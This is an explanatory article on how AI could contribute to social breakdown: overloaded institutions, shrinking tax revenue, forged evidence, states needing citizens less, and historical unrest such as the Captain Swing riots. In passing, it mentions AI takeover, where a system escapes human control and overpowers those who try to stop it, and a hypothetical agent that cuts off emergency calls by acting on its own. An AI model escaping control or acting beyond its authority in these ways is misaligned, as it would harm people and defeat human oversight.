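# Social breakdown as a catastrophic risk from AI: weakened institutions, violence, war and unreliable essential services

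## Institutions, social order and what counts as breakdown

Social breakdown is one of several ways researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe, even without a machine taking control. AI might put large numbers of people out of work, make fraud and cyberattacks cheap, fill public debate with fabricated material, or introduce new faults into power grids and payment networks. Courts, police forces, utilities and governments would then have more to deal with, and some might cope badly. Unrest, crime, war or a loss of essential services (food, water, electricity, communications, payments, health care and emergency response) could follow, leaving society less able to handle the next danger.

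States collapsed and power grids failed long before language models existed. Much of the evidence on social breakdown therefore comes from history, economics and disaster research, and it is hard to work out what AI adds to the risk.

### How institutions keep order

An institution is an organisation or settled set of rules that people rely on to coordinate, such as a court, a police force, a bank or an election. Scholars tend to stress either the organisations or the rules. In *Institutions* (1991), the economist Douglass North uses the word for rules, including customs and taboos as well as constitutions and property rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* is mainly about organisations, in which people fill distinct roles with set tasks. Both matter here, because a law can remain valid while the organisation that enforces it collapses.

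North used game theory to explain why societies need institutions. People find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know how the others have behaved before, and are few in number. All three conditions hold in a village, but none hold in a city of strangers, where a seller can take the money and disappear. Merchants found partial remedies. They sent relatives along with the cargo, and Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean jointly shunned agents who cheated any one of them. But personal ties and ostracism work less well as exchange becomes more complex and anonymous. North argued that a society then needs effective impersonal enforcement, so that contracts bind even strangers who will never deal with each other again. This is expensive. North cites an estimate that the part of the American economy devoted to making and securing transactions, such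 as finance, insurance and trade, grew from 25 percent of national product in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970.

Enforcement deters cheating and violence. Courts and arbitrators also settle disputes, which gives someone with a grievance an alternative to revenge. Unemployment benefits, public hospitals and deposit guarantees insure people against misfortune, so that one bad year does not leave a family with nothing to lose. When these institutions work, strangers can rely on one another without thinking about it. The result is social order, the condition in which most people can expect safety, kept agreements and working services without using force themselves. A district where every shopkeeper pays gunmen may be quiet, but it does not have social order in this sense, because the shopkeepers have to hire force themselves.

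Governments are especially important because they regulate and coordinate the other institutions. How well they can do this depends on state capacity, which is their ability to raise revenue, enforce rules and deliver services. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) divides state capacity into extractive capacity (collecting taxes), coercive capacity (keeping borders and internal order) and administrative capacity (making policy and running services). The paper combines many indicators into yearly estimates for states from 1960 to 2015 and finds the three dimensions strongly interrelated. This is plausibly because each depends on the others. A tax office needs records and honest officials, police need pay, and neither can work well in territory the state does not control. Damage to one kind of capacity could therefore spread to the others, although a correlation across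 countries cannot show how fast or how often. The paper also distinguishes what a state can do from what it chooses to do, so a government that declines to regulate AI companies is not necessarily weak.

An institution can do more with the same capacity when people obey it willingly. Legitimacy, in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, is the public belief that an institution has the right to be obeyed. Weber thought such belief produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit does. A tax office that most people regard as entitled to their money can concentrate on the few who refuse to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this descriptive sense with a moral one, in which an authority is legitimate only if its power is justified. The descriptive sense suits a study of breakdown because researchers can use surveys and behaviour to find out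 what people believe. A fall in legitimacy in this sense may be deserved, for example when an institution has mistreated people, but it still makes order harder to keep.

### What one emergency call needs

Australians call police, fire and ambulance services by dialling 000, or Triple Zero. In a submission on the future of the service, the telephone company Optus described how a mobile call passes from the handset through the caller's network, then through the network of the carrier that runs the national answering point, to the operator there and finally to the emergency service. Optus called each of these parties a potential point of failure. It had an interest in spreading the blame, but its description is sound. The response also depends on other institutions. Taxpayers fund the ambulance, a hospital has to admit the patient, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media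 Authority, holds carriers to a legal duty that it describes as carrying emergency calls successfully at all times.

On 18 September 2025 this arrangement failed across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Optus had given its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions for a firewall upgrade, and Nokia had chosen a wrong method, which shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls took another path, but emergency calls did not (RNZ, 2025). The outage lasted almost 14 hours. *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* (James) reports that 455 of the 605 emergency calls made in that time failed to connect, and that the outage was linked to two deaths. James Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department, told senators that Optus did not notify the department until 2:45 in the afternoon, and that seven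 minutes later it said the matter was resolved and had involved up to 10 calls. His *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* also gave an early count of three deaths.

The ambulances, crews and hospitals were all in place that day, but one badly planned maintenance job cut them off from the people who needed them. The organisations that might have raised the alarm did not know about the problem.

### From local disruption to existential catastrophe

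The Optus outage was a local disruption, meaning a failure of order or services that is limited in area or duration and that institutions repair with their usual means. Engineers restored the service the same day. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) reports that an independent reviewer then identified at least ten mistakes, and that in July 2026 the regulator sued Optus over 1,005 alleged breaches, which could bring penalties of more than A$250 million.

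The repair was not as good as that suggests. An Optus outage in November 2023 had already cut off about 10 million people and left thousands unable to reach Triple Zero. The government's reviewer concluded that "no single body could see the whole picture", as quoted in ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure included a custodian to oversee the service from end to end. The deadlier failure came afterwards. In September 2026 a further Optus fault, lasting 76 minutes, disrupted some emergency calls, according to The Straits Times' *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*. Service returned each time, so each event counts as a disruption, but the recurrence is better evidence of a persistent weakness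 than any single outage.

Social breakdown is a lasting loss of social order or essential services that institutions cannot repair with their usual means. Neither a week of riots that ordinary policing ends nor a long recession in which courts and hospitals keep working qualifies. National breakdown is social breakdown across most of a country. The standard example is Somalia, where rebels drove out President Siad Barre in January 1991, rival militias fought over the capital, famine struck in 1992, and there was no permanent central government again until 2012. There is no sharp line between a bad disruption and a breakdown. How long a loss must last, and when emergency measures stop counting as usual means, are judgments that need to be stated for each case.

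A global catastrophe is an event that kills or severely harms people worldwide. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites a rough threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Permanence is a very high bar, because survivors of a disaster might rebuild even without the food, troops and mediators that Somalia received from functioning countries.

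Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are strict on this point. Global disruption does not imply the collapse of civilisation, they argue, and collapse does not imply extinction, since people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. They put the relation in a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability that humanity avoids every such outcome given that C has happened. Then

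P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q).

Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers for their formula. As an invented example, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 95 percent chance of then avoiding a permanent outcome would give an existential risk of 0.5 percent by this route. Someone can therefore consistently believe that AI-driven breakdown is fairly likely and that it will almost certainly not end humanity's future. The formula leaves out existential outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence over AI-run institutions, which they count separately.

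### The causal chain

The argument that AI could bring about breakdown has four steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. AI changes a condition on which an institution depends, such as the number of people in work, the cost of an attack or the trustworthiness of a recorded voice. Employers may adopt AI slowly, however, or its benefits may offset the strain.
2. The institution weakens. It may instead adapt: banks can change how they verify customers, and police can use AI too.
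3. Violence or service failure follows. Often it doesn't. Countries can live with high unemployment or distrusted parliaments for decades without an uprising.
4. The society's ability to respond to further dangers falls. A shock can also have the opposite effect, if it frightens a government into repairs that it had put off.

In Chin's example of the early steps, automation causes mass unemployment, which causes political instability and societal breakdown. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives an example of the last step, in which political polarisation could make legislators unwilling to compromise, so that laws against serious dangers fail to pass.

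Both accounts are plausible, but a chain like this can mislead because each step sounds reasonable once the reader has accepted the one before. If each of the three transitions had an even chance of happening given the previous one, the full sequence would occur one time in eight. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call for a separate argument for every transition, and warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole chain.

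Later steps can also cause earlier ones. A service failure can destroy trust in the government that allowed it, in which case step three causes step two. Weak institutions and violence would then occur together in the data whichever came first, so natural experiments and careful dating of events are more useful here than simple comparisons between countries.

### Three roles for AI

Even where the whole chain holds, AI may have had little to do with it. We can judge its role by asking what would have happened without the AI system. AI is a direct cause if the harm would not have occurred without something the system did or produced. It is an amplifier if the weakness already existed and AI made the harm more likely, larger or faster. It is background if AI was in use but events would have gone much the same without it.

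Emergency calls can illustrate all three. If an AI agent managing a telephone network applies a faulty configuration on its own and cuts off Triple Zero, the agent is a direct cause. If pranksters use synthetic voices to flood a call centre that has been short of staff for years, AI is an amplifier. The real Optus outage of September 2025 stemmed from wrong instructions and a wrong choice of method. If Optus was also using a chatbot to answer billing questions that week, the chatbot was background.

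The test is hard to apply to the call centre flooded by synthetic voices. Without them, the lines would have stayed open that day, which suggests direct causation, but with enough staff they might have stayed open anyway. Calling AI an amplifier in such cases keeps attention on the older weakness, which is often cheaper to fix.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three related categories: AI-driven risk, in which a system's own decisions do much of the harm; AI-enabled risk, in which a person uses AI to do harm; and sociotechnical risk, which arises from the way people, organisations and machines interact. Their categories depend on who or what is behind the harm, while the three roles above depend on how much difference AI made. A criminal's use of AI could therefore count as a direct cause, an amplifier or background, depending on what the criminal could have done without it.

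### Breakdown among the other AI dangers

Social breakdown differs from an AI takeover, in which a system with its own goals escapes human control and overpowers the people who try to stop it. Breakdown can happen even if every machine involved does exactly what its owner wants. It also differs from an attack with a single engineered weapon, such as a pathogen designed with AI help. Chin classes that danger as intentional, first-order and linear: a malicious person uses a capable model to make the weapon, releases it and causes mass casualties. Breakdown is often unintended and mostly second-order, meaning that it follows from other consequences of AI.

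Protection against social breakdown has to come largely from strengthening institutions. Developers can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology and restrict who may use it, but no comparable test would show whether a country's courts can survive a tenfold rise in fraud, because that depends mostly on the courts. Social breakdown can also increase the risks from terrorists and rogue AI, since a state in disarray is less able to guard against either.

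Published lists of catastrophic AI risks usually class breakdown as a "systemic" or "structural" risk. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a page from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, has three headings, which are bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, also separates such risks from misuse and from misaligned systems, and compares them to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused. Two philosophers have discussed the idea more fully. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an "accumulative" hypothesis in which many smaller disruptions build up, and Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a model in which harms worsen one another.

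Chin surveyed many of these lists and found their categories fairly subjective. Chin's own six categories are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Breakdown is not one of them, but Chin mentions it as an example of second-order effects, which Chin considers neglected. It may lack its own category partly because most lists sort dangers by where they start. A breakdown could start with a cyberattack, a wave of layoffs or a border clash, so it could belong in several categories at once.

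## How AI can weaken institutions

AI can weaken an institution by sending it more work than it can process, by shrinking the revenue that pays for it, or by making people doubt the evidence and officials it relies on. It can also leave an institution strong but remove its reasons to serve the public. Support for these claims is uneven, because overload and lost revenue can be calculated, while the concern that strong institutions will stop serving the public rests mostly on historical analogy.

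*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes institutions as systems that process information in three stages. Citizens send in votes, complaints, petitions and lawsuits. Officials weigh these and decide. The institution then explains its decisions, so that people can contest them and adjust what they ask for next. AI can do damage at every stage even if each model is honest and obeys its developer's rules. If one agency receives a million polite, well-argued submissions, the developer has no faulty output to fix, as it would if a model produced a toxic sentence. The paper calls such dangers sociopolitical risks, and adds that AI safety itself depends on working institutions, because someone has to decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it. It argues about mechanisms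 more than it measures effects.

### Overload

The effort of writing to a public office limits how many letters it receives. Someone who wants to contest a parking fine has to find the rules and write a letter, and many people decide it isn't worth the time. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) points out that this effort has kept the number of comments, appeals and records requests low enough for human staff to read. A language model can write the letter in seconds, but a clerk still has to read it, check its facts and reply, and in many settings the law obliges the agency to process whatever arrives.

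Queueing theory shows how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose an office can handle m cases a day, and a cases arrive on an average day. In the simplest standard model, cases arrive at random, vary in how long they take, and pass through a single desk in order. The average time W that a case spends in the office, in days from arrival to completion, is then

W = 1/(m − a).

On average the office holds a/(m − a) cases, and dividing that by the daily arrivals gives the time each one spends there. For an office with m = 100:

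| Cases arriving per day | Average time per case | Average number of cases in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 100 | no limit | no limit |

Going from 80 to 99 cases a day is an increase of less than a quarter, but it makes the average case take twenty times as long. This happens because an office can't use idle hours on a quiet day to handle cases that arrive later, and an office close to its limit of 100 cases a day has few spare hours to catch up after a busy day. Above that limit the backlog keeps growing. At 110 arrivals a day, it grows by ten cases daily, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days.

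Real offices have several desks, put urgent cases first and can hire. W is also a long-run average, which a queue running at 99 percent of capacity takes hundreds of days to reach, so a week-long flood of cases does much less harm than the table suggests. A small permanent increase is worse, and the harm depends on how much spare capacity the office had. Ten extra cases a day would double the average time in an office that receives 80, which people might not notice, but would push an office that receives 95 past its capacity.

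The people who send the extra cases may mean no harm. If everyone else is submitting more, each applicant does better by submitting more too, which slows the channel for everyone, a situation game theorists call a congestion game.

There is good evidence that a flood of paperwork can tie up a public office. After the 2020 US election, activists swamped local election offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move substantial staff time from running elections to retrieving documents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use this case to illustrate overload, but it involved no AI. They also cite studies finding that language models can generate enough submissions to overwhelm a public-comment system, but these studies don't show that this has happened. The evidence that AI contributes to overload in courts and agencies is therefore much weaker than the evidence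 that overload occurs. Where AI does contribute, it will usually make an existing flood worse.

Some of the ways an overloaded agency can defend itself weaken it further. It can try to filter out machine-written text, but detection works less well once someone paraphrases or lightly edits the text, and a filter strict enough to reduce the load would also turn away some of the many genuine applicants who use AI to write. Fees and longer forms reduce the number of submissions more reliably, but they also deter people with little money or time. At the extreme, an agency may ask for rules that suspend its duty to respond, and its queue would then look manageable because fewer people were getting through.

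Some damage would remain even if every submission came from a verified citizen. Officials have treated a long, well-argued letter as a rough sign that its writer cared about the subject or knew something about it. When anyone can produce such a letter with AI, officials can infer very little from it. An agency could then misread what the public wants even if it followed every procedure.

### The tax base

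An agency with a backlog needs money for more staff, and automation could reduce the money available by shrinking tax revenue from work. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) calculate that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024. In a later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) puts the share that comes from labour at about two-thirds. The first figure is probably higher because individual income tax falls on dividends and capital gains as well as pay. Brookings' *Future tax policy* gives a figure of about three-quarters, based on 2023 data from a Congressional report. Britain relies less on labour, with income tax and national insurance supplying 42 percent of its tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need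 to think about taxing AI*.

The effect of AI job losses on government budgets depends as much on which jobs disappear as on how many. Wenger cites an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work, with lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals most affected. People in these jobs pay a large share of income tax. If they lose their jobs, the government collects less tax and also spends more, because some of them claim support.

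Price and Suresh simulated how this would affect government budgets, both in a world where AI replaces all human labour and in a transitional one where it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. They varied whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the companies that sell AI charge monopoly prices or roughly what the systems cost to run. If AI companies are monopolists, most of the lost wages turn into profit, which governments can tax, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If they charge close to cost, there is little profit to tax. AI-provided services undercut ordinary firms, prices fall, and tax receipts fall with them even if the economy produces as much as before. Even when displaced workers look for new jobs and find similar pay, the budget takes a shock equivalent to a recession.

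David Ramli also made this argument in a Bloomberg feature in July 2026. According to The Insider's *МВФ провел симуляцию «ИИ-апокалипсиса»*, a Russian-language summary, the feature described a closed exercise at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in December 2025, in which about 50 experts concluded that the most realistic doomsday scenario was an erosion of income tax. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026) quotes Ramli as saying that falling revenue, rising costs and years of uncertainty could bring decades of instability, enough to topple governments.

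The IMF's own account of the exercise is less alarming. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report that participants assumed AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. In the first session they also assumed that governments would not change their policies. On those assumptions, they expected the labour tax base to shrink and social spending to rise, but output to rise as well. Because this forecast assumes that governments do nothing, it gives them a good reason to act but is weak evidence that they will fall.

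Whether revenue falls at all depends on a race between growth and the shift from wages to profits. Let Y be national income, s the share of it that goes to labour, and t_L and t_K the average tax rates on labour and capital income. Revenue is then

R = Y × [t_L × s + t_K × (1 − s)].

Suppose a state taxes labour income at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and labour receives 60 percent of national income. The state then collects 21 percent of national income. If labour's share drops to 50 percent, the state collects 20 percent, and the economy has to be 5 percent larger to raise the same revenue. If labour's share halves to 30 percent, the economy has to be about 17 percent larger. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, suggests that AI could add around half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. At that pace, the extra growth would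 take about ten years to make up for the smaller shift and more than thirty to make up for the larger one.

The historical record is somewhat reassuring about the size of the shift. ITIF (2026), a US think tank on technology policy, finds that labour's share stayed at about 57 to 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, and that it would have to fall sharply before revenue did. But the past is a poor guide if AI can do most of the work that displaced workers would move on to.

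Budget models that include growth mostly suggest that AI would improve federal finances in the United States. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, by 2030. The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its share of income. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a very large productivity boom could cut deficits by about 5 percentage points of GDP by 2036, but that AI-specific effects, such as support for displaced workers, higher interest rates and longer lives, could offset more than half of that reduction.

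Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, disagree with the RAND simulations about how job loss affects the budget. In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a summary of their work in World Commerce Review, they assume that other people's longer hours or better skills make up for the lost work. Under that assumption, displacement badly hurts the workers who lose their jobs but doesn't separately change the budget outlook. The disagreement is therefore about whether, and how soon, the economy replaces the lost labour.

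Taxing capital more heavily is the obvious remedy. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists top US federal rates of 37 percent on labour income, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. A company that earns $100 pays $21, and a shareholder who takes the other $79 as a taxable gain pays almost $19, so the combined rate of about 40 percent is close to the top rate on labour. But retirement accounts and charitable endowments own many of the shares, so much of the money avoids the second tax and revenue falls. Legislators could narrow such exemptions, but capital can move abroad and its owners can resist. The Insider notes that France failed to pass a 2 percent tax on fortunes above €100 million. It also cites an estimate by the economist Lee Lockwood that replacing US income taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate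 of about 33 percent.

The optimistic budget models are also limited because they describe the country where the biggest AI companies are based. If accountants elsewhere lose their jobs to software sold from California, their government loses their income tax and may collect little from the seller. Barhoumi and colleagues expect this problem to be worst in countries that mainly consume AI services. The problem is still a forecast. Georgieva, who heads the IMF, wrote in October 2026 that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, in the same week as a speech in which AI was described as a slow-moving tsunami (The Irish Times, *‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026).

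### Trust in evidence and in officials

Courts, newsrooms and election offices rely on recordings, documents and witnesses to establish what happened. A recording is useful evidence because it is much more likely to exist if the event took place than if it did not. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an official took a bribe, and then hears a recording of it. If such a recording would turn up for 90 percent of guilty officials and 1 percent of innocent ones, the probability of guilt rises to 91 percent. If forgery is so easy that one would also turn up for 30 percent of innocent officials, the probability rises only to 25 percent. The numbers are invented, but forgery can do harm in this way without fooling anybody, because a judge who reasons correctly can no longer convict and a guilty official can call a genuine recording a fake.

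Forgery is partly another form of overload, because checking a fake takes more work than making one. In January 2024, days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, robocalls with a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in the state and urged them to save their vote for November. The calls appeared to come from a local Democratic official, and investigators in several states had to trace them. In March 2022, a crude fake video showed the Ukrainian president calling for surrender. People debunked it quickly, but the government had to spend time on a rebuttal in the first weeks of the invasion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who describe both incidents, note that the video predates today's widely available generators. Both incidents show that a forger can choose a moment when officials can least spare the time for a correction, such as the eve of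 a vote, an invasion or an epidemic. Neither is evidence that people stopped trusting the institution involved.

Institutions can adapt by judging a recording less by how it looks and more by where it came from. Courts have long dealt with forged signatures and doctored photographs by asking who made a document and who has had it since. Banks can call a customer back on a known number. Such checks work, but they take time, and people without a lawyer or a long paper trail may find them harder to pass.

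Officials can also lose trust through their own use of AI. If an agency refuses a benefit on the advice of a system that nobody there can explain, it can't tell the applicant why, so the applicant can't challenge the reasoning. Reviewers can examine a sample of such decisions, but perhaps not all of them when there are millions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also worry that governments will buy their AI systems from a few companies and adopt those companies' judgments about what is acceptable, which voters did not choose.

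AI is not to blame for the distrust that already exists. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that approval of the US Congress fell to 9 percent in November 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that people have overstated the effects of online "filter bubbles". People can also doubt evidence without losing faith in an institution's legitimacy. For example, a voter can dismiss a fake recording and still believe that the election office has the right to count the votes.

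### AI as a source of state capacity

Governments can also use AI to process cases faster. By the queue formula, if the office with 99 arrivals a day uses AI to raise its capacity from 100 cases to 120, the average time falls from one day to about 0.05 days, which is what it was at 80 arrivals. If AI doubles both arrivals and capacity, to 198 and 200, the average time falls by half, because delay depends on the gap between the two numbers. A surge of machine-written claims therefore does no lasting harm to an agency whose own tools improve as fast.

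Tax offices could gain as well. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget?* suggests that AI could catch improper payments and help the US tax agency choose whom to audit, and Barhoumi and colleagues recommend using AI to improve tax compliance. Collecting more from existing taxes would offset some of the revenue lost to automation. These gains are only prospects so far. An AI system that sorts incoming cases also determines who gets heard, and its errors could fall on the same groups every time.

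The bigger difficulty is that such tools need a competent government to introduce them. Participants in the IMF exercise saw state capacity as a binding constraint on sharing the gains from AI widely. A tax office with poor records and unpaid staff probably can't buy and supervise a good system the way a well-run one can, so AI may widen the gap between strong and weak states.

### When states need people less

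Some researchers think a more capable state could itself be a danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them rights.

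AI could remove these reasons one at a time. If AI systems produce most of the output, government revenue depends on their profits rather than on an educated workforce. If machines handle surveillance and much of the fighting, a government doesn't need to worry that its troops will refuse to fire on a crowd from their own towns, and it may be able to stop a protest before it begins. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may find it too complex to use against the state. Elections could continue, but officials would have less to fear from ignoring the result. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil or other external income and can be less responsive to citizens because they need little tax revenue from them.

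Kulveit and colleagues accept that life in such a state might look good for a long time, with less crime and petty corruption, higher tax revenues and more efficient services. This would not be social breakdown by the definition used so far, because order would hold and services would run. The danger is that people might be able to do little if the state later stopped looking after them. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent and global, and could even lead to extinction.

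Carvalho describes a faster and more violent version. Western governments built welfare states partly because they feared revolution, and Carvalho argues that an elite with capable AI and robots would neither fear revolution nor need workers. It would then have no incentive to pay for a universal basic income, and might undo reforms such as public education. The damage could be worse if a few AI companies, closely tied to the security services, absorbed much of the world economy. It could also be worse if people stopped investing in skills that machines already have, so that human productivity collapsed and growth never accelerated. Carvalho sees the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the nearest precedent.

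Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that deserves attention because it would be so bad. It also depends on conditions that may not hold. Power would become concentrated only if leading AI companies kept rivals out, which Carvalho thought less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive open model in January 2025. Cheap AI would not prevent the other two developments.

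The rentier comparison is weaker than it first appears, because outside income does not by itself make a government stop responding to its citizens. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. Much seems to depend on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Partial automation could also give some people more leverage. If a power grid needs only fifty engineers, those fifty can force a government to negotiate by going on strike. The argument is strongest when machines can replace nearly everyone, including those engineers and the soldiers a government might send to do their jobs. For some time before that, citizens would still have votes and bargaining power, which they could use to secure lasting claims on the wealth that AI creates.

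This argument is also in tension with the one about taxes, because the same state cannot face both dangers at once. A government can ignore its citizens only if it collects plenty from AI, and a government that AI has impoverished still needs their money. Different states could face different dangers, though, and which one a country faces may depend largely on whether the AI companies pay their taxes there.

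## Job loss, unrest and political extremism

AI could cause unrest through mass unemployment, though people who lose their jobs seldom riot. In the early 1930s, social researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed and left most families without work. Although the villagers had good reason to be angry and plenty of free time, most were resigned. They borrowed fewer library books than before and became less involved in politics.

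### From a lost job to a riot

Collective violence usually requires more than material loss. People have to see the loss as an injustice rather than bad luck, and they need someone within reach to blame. They also have to organise, or at least expect others to join them. The state can help prevent violence by compensating people for their losses or by making violence too risky to try.

Hardship alone is a weak motive because everyone shares the gains from a successful protest, including those who stayed at home, but only those who took part risk punishment. A simple model from the economics of rebellion has a person join if

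d × B + S > q × C.

Here B is what the person gains if the protest succeeds, and d is how much one extra participant raises the chance of success. S is the value the person places on taking part, out of anger, principle or loyalty to friends. C is the cost of punishment, and q is the chance of being punished. Suppose success would save the person $50,000 in wages, and one more participant raises the chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The expected gain is $5. If there is a 1 percent chance of a punishment that costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200. Doubling the hardship adds only $5 to the expected gain, although it may also reduce C, since someone without a job can't be fired. A strong sense of injustice raises S, which can easily be enough to make the person take part.

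The risk to each person also falls as the crowd grows, so some people will riot only once enough others have. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in how many others one person waits for can decide whether a riot spreads. In his example, 100 people are in a square. The first will riot even if nobody else does, the second will join once one person has started, the third once two have, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the riot stops at one person, although the crowd is almost exactly as angry as before. Average hardship is therefore a poor guide to when unrest will break out.

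### Threshing machines and the Captain Swing riots

The best evidence that labour-saving machines can cause riots comes from English farms. Labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating the harvested crop with a hand flail to loosen the grain. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed fewer of them. From August 1830, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium, labourers and craftsmen set fires, attacked officials and smashed machines. The more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties became known as the Captain Swing riots, after the name on the rioters' threatening letters.

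In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They identified machines from 549 newspaper advertisements and from agricultural surveys, then compared their locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent where machines had spread.

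That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or something else about a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on clay had about as much unrest as the others before 1830, and they had similar population densities and spending on poor relief. But they acquired fewer machines and had fewer riots in 1830–32. This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, provided that soil affected unrest only through the machines.

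The size of the effect is less certain. In a simple regression, each recorded machine is associated with 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. The estimate based on soil is 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots per recorded machine. Missing records probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a machine recorded in the advertisements. If the records missed eight out of nine machines everywhere, each recorded machine would represent nine real ones, and the larger estimate would fall to about 0.7 riots per machine, which is a rough figure but more believable than 6.

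The effect of the machines also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. It was about a third as large in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work. It was larger where landowners had enclosed the commons where labourers had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as only suggestive, because the soil method works poorly in the smaller samples. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth argued that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs.

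The riots did not amount to social breakdown. The army suppressed them, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, and a period of political reform followed. Threshing was also an unusually harsh case because it was the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most counties, and the machines created few skilled jobs to replace it. Caprettini and Voth note that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare since, but don't think this calm is guaranteed.

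### Budget cuts

A government can make up for lost wages with income support, but it might cut that support if AI reduced its tax revenue. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth (2020) examined budget cuts and unrest in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. They used New York Times reports to count each year's riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when spending rose, 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 when cuts reached 5 percent.

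A recession could cause both the cuts and the unrest. Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth, and for the years after 1970 also for unemployment, and still found the link. They then used only the part of each country's cuts that its neighbours' cuts the year before could predict, on the theory that governments copy one another. A cut of 2.5 percent of GDP goes with 0.16 more incidents per 10 million people in the simple regression and 1.7 more in the one based on neighbours, compared with an average of 0.72. As with the threshing machines, the direction of the effect is better established than its size, since recessions and protest movements can also cross borders. Ponticelli and Voth tried to rule out such spillovers by excluding neighbours that had unrest and controlling for growth in the others.

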